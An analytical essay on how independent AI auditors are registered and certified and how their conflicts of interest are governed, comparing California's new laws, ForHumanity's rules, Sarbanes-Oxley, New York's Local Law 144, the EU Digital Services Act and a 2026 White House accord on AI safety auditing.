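In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that federal agencies help develop guidelines for AI audits and auditors, including standards for certifying auditors. The recommendation was part of the Biden administration's work on AI, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of that work in January 2025. In September 2025 the UK government published a plan for the AI assurance industry. It proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration of individuals, but it did not restrict who could provide AI assurance.

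California went further on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating organisations that verify AI systems, which is closer to accrediting firms. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, which includes any audit of the internal controls or processes an AI system needs to comply with state law.

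Registration is formally a licence to practise, but it involves no test of competence. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants pay an annual fee and submit their contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certifications they hold and their standard operating procedure. They must also explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy, although they can redact trade secrets. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

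The tougher rules apply after registration. An auditor's team must collectively have the skills for the job. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", a partial concession to the Chamber of Commerce's point. They must also disclose in their reports what they could not examine. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The state, unlike ForHumanity, can therefore bar someone from doing covered audits. It can also adopt further standards of competence, which could later include an exam.

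Licensed accountants must register too, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and team skills if they follow their own profession's standards. Complaints against them go to California's accountancy board. An FHCA gets no such concession and can only list the credential on the registration form.

The law probably would not apply to most journalists, because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. But if a trade union hired a university researcher to check whether an employer's software has the controls that state law requires, that could well be a covered audit, and the researcher would have to register first.

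The software industry's main objection, raised by the Business Software Alliance, was that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

Nobody in California needs permission to audit AI until 2029. Neither New York City's hiring law nor the EU AI Act, whose notified bodies are organisations, requires individual auditors to pass an exam.

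Companies may need auditors before California's register opens. Illinois has already passed an AI safety law that requires an audit, and the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (July 2026) complained that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, companies will have to choose auditors without the register for about two years.

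## What independence requires and whether the rules secure it

An auditor who knows the law and can run every test may still pass a bad system to keep a client. ForHumanity tries to prevent this with rules about money, advice and referrals. The rules bind audit firms through the criteria licence and individual auditors through the FHCA code.

### ForHumanity's rules

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* defines independence as receiving nothing from the auditee beyond reasonable audit fees. A firm can offer both auditing and advice, but it can't provide both to the same client within twelve months. A certification body may not sell an audit client any other service.

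The manual also forbids advisers and certification bodies to "regularly guide clients to each other excessively", in case they become too comfortable with each other's work. Suppose firm A advises a retailer that firm B audits, while B advises a bank that A audits. Neither firm has advised its own audit client, but each has a reason to be lenient about the other's work. ForHumanity doesn't specify how many referrals are excessive. If only a few certification bodies exist, an adviser might send most of its clients to the same one without any deal between them.

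It is also unclear how long an adviser is barred from auditing its client. ForHumanity's list of roles gives no end date for the ban, but the licence terms limit it to twelve months. Firms will presumably follow the licence.

Bucheli and the ethics committee require individual FHCAs to report any loans from an auditee and any shares or other financial interest in it. FHCAs must also report whether they were "recently" a director, officer or employee of the auditee, though the reporting rule doesn't define "recently". An FHCA who hides a conflict can lose the credential.

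The IAAA's planned code of conduct would be the natural place for a rule on conflicts of interest, but a rule as strict as ForHumanity's would restrict some of the IAAA founders' businesses.

### What Enron does and doesn't show

Carrier and Brown cite Arthur Andersen's collapse to show that liability matters. The collapse is better evidence that liability punishes auditors than that it deters them, because Andersen approved Enron's accounts knowing that it could be sued.

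Enron is also the standard example used to argue for separating audit from advice. In 2000 Andersen earned about $27 million from Enron for consulting and other work, on top of its $25 million audit fee. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ForHumanity cites as the source of its definition of independence. ForHumanity's manual misdates the act to 2001 and simplifies what it says.

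The Act doesn't ban all other income. It lists services that a firm may not sell to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources
- broking and investment banking
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

The PCAOB can add to the list. The auditor can sell any other service, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. ForHumanity's wording is closer to another rule in the Act, which bars the committee's members from taking consulting fees from the company.

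ForHumanity is therefore stricter than American law about auditors' other income. But the Act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are under review, to hire, pay and oversee the audit firm. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. The manual's sections on independence and collusion have no equivalent of either rule.

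Research is mixed on whether consulting fees compromise auditors' independence. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more non-audit work from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Even if consulting had been banned, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose by upsetting Enron.

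### How a compliant auditor could still be biased

Suppose that in January 2027 an adviser helps the French retailer choose its 70% threshold and write its procedures. Another firm grants the first certificate that spring. In February 2028 the adviser returns as the auditor for the renewal. The licence terms allow this because thirteen months have passed, but the adviser would be judging the threshold and procedures it helped to produce.

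ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, suggests a two-year gap before someone who advised a client helps audit that client. The gap works only if the client has replaced the advice in the meantime. A better rule would bar a firm from auditing any control it designed for as long as the client uses that control.

Dependence on one client is a bigger gap. A certification body with €1 million in revenue could earn €700,000 of it from a single auditee without breaking ForHumanity's independence rules, as long as all of that money was for audits. The international ethics code for accountants treats such dependence as a threat in itself. If a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have an outside accountant review the audit. After five years, the firm must normally resign. ForHumanity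 could easily copy this rule, though it would be hard on new firms, which often start with one or two clients.

The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor. If it expects one certification body to be strict, it can approach another, and certification bodies know this. ForHumanity can reply that they all apply the same criteria and that it can inspect their working papers. This should limit the problem, but certification bodies have enough discretion over evidence that companies still have a reason to look for a lenient one.

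Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although the company thought the money should come from pooled or government sources, which did not yet exist. Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding such work, and no standard for what evaluators could see or how they should report it.

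ForHumanity's rules wouldn't obviously cover Accenture's use of Claude Code. They restrict what an auditor sells to the auditee, but here the evaluator is the auditee's customer. An evaluator whose business relies on a product may still be reluctant to publish bad news about it.

Personal ties are even harder to write rules for. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines two siblings who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical.

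Bak-Coleman is criticizing AEF-1, a set of independence conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, which he thinks would allow much of this. The FHCA code does better on recent employment, and its general duty to report conflicts should cover the job offer. But disclosure does not remove the brother's fear of losing future access, and any auditor who wants repeat business will share that fear.

### ForHumanity's own conflicts

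ForHumanity writes the criteria, certifies the auditors and inspects their work, but it also earns licence fees from the firms that employ those auditors. Each extra audit therefore brings it money, while a stricter criterion might deter customers and expelling a bad firm would reduce its income.

In its defence, ForHumanity points out that it is a non-profit and does no audits or advisory work itself. Its uniform licence terms also stop it from rewarding a friendly firm with a discount. Governments can reject its criteria, and under its model a national accreditation body would regularly review both ForHumanity and its certification of individuals.

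These are useful safeguards, especially the separation from audit firms. But a charity has to cover its costs, and it can want more licence income even without shareholders. Outside supervision could be a stronger safeguard, although the UK regulator has not yet approved ForHumanity's scheme. Where no government has approved the criteria, ForHumanity decides when to change them.

American financial audit had a similar problem. The FASB used to rely partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies with an interest in its standards. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced these with a compulsory levy on listed companies, which also pays for most of the PCAOB's work. The Act also moved responsibility for auditing standards and inspections for listed companies from the accountants' own association to the PCAOB. ForHumanity can't levy a tax, but it could publish its licence income and let another body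 inspect the audits and discipline the auditors.

### What improves an auditor's work

Financial auditors already have exams, licences, independence rules and outside inspectors, and many of their audits are still poor. In 2025 the PCAOB reported that 39% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2024 had serious deficiencies, down from 46% a year earlier. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

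Carrier's side can fairly reply that the public knows about these failures only because somebody inspects the auditors. That is a good argument for inspection, but it also suggests that a certified AI auditor whose work nobody rechecks deserves less trust than an accountant, whatever the rules on conflicts of interest.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the treatment group:

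- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on the study's combined measure, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

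This is strong evidence that the auditee's control over the auditor can corrupt an audit, and that changing it helps. The regulator had already approved these auditors, so official recognition alone had not kept them honest. But the experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment rather than the repeat measurements or the bonus.

The repeat measurements would also be the hardest part to copy. A technician can return to a chimney and take another reading, and somebody could recalculate the selection rates of the French retailer's software, but no instrument exists to check whether the retailer's committee held a real debate. The rest of the reform would be easier. ForHumanity could collect fees from the organizations being audited, assign certification bodies at random from those with the right skills, and pay them itself. That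 would give it even more power over firms it already licenses and inspects, which is another reason to give the job to somebody else.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022) compared audit systems in finance, the environment, health and other fields, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the owners of algorithms accountable. Much depends on who selects the auditor, what the auditor can see, whether the public gets the results and whether anyone has to act on them. An auditor with no ties to the company can still be useless if the company decides which data to hand over. Raji and colleagues recommended a national oversight board that would accredit auditors and help them get access. ForHumanity's three-party contract gives no such access to university researchers or journalists the company hasn't hired.

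### Laws that already require independent auditors

New York City and the EU both have laws requiring the auditors of some algorithms to be independent. The table compares their rules with ForHumanity's and with those for financial audits in the United States.

| | ForHumanity | Sarbanes-Oxley | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier work on the thing under audit | Barred for 12 months | Listed services barred during the audit and the period it covers | Barred for good if the auditor helped use, develop or distribute the tool | Barred for 12 months before the audit and 12 months after |
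| Unrelated paid services | Barred | Some allowed, with approval | No specific ban | Allowed |
| Limit on long relationships | None in the independence rules | Lead partner changes after five years | None | Ten years in a row |
| Who chooses the auditor | The auditee | Independent directors | The employer or vendor | The platform |

Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, repeat it every year and publish a summary. The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment". The auditor is subject to the bar on past involvement, and also may not work for the employer or vendor during the audit or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition requires no exam, degree or experience. The adviser in the thirteen-month case would be excluded if the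 advice had helped to develop the tool. On that point, the definition is stricter than ForHumanity's licence.

Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Jacob Metcalf, a founding member of the IAAA, co-wrote the paper.

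Metcalf also worked on *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with people who carried out or dealt with these audits. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, a problem Raji and colleagues had warned about. An employer can hire an auditor who meets every part of the city's definition and still fail to give them the data.

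Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so complaints were unlikely to reveal much. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When they tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

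The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Besides the limits in the table, it forbids fees that depend on the result and requires auditors to have proven expertise. Platforms must publish the reports but can remove confidential information. These rules are more complete than New York's, but the platforms still choose their own auditors.

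### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, through its AI business, xAI. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each must have internal controls on its most advanced models and a team to check them. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls work as intended, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of this.

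The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported that Trump considered it morally binding and thought AI firms should police themselves (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord doesn't define the auditor's qualifications or independence, so the firm that designed a company's controls could also audit them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it also fails to explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the omission is plain from the text.

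Signatories can set their own tests for independence. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has given staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. The other five companies don't have to follow Anthropic's policy.

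In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the 31st of the month. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies would also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by then, and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they are due to have the standards that the auditors might check them against. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

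On Pondering AI, before the accord, Carrier complained that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for independent audits though his company had not had one. Carrier said OpenAI had "no chance in hell" of passing. OpenAI has now promised to hire an auditor, but the accord sets no pass mark.
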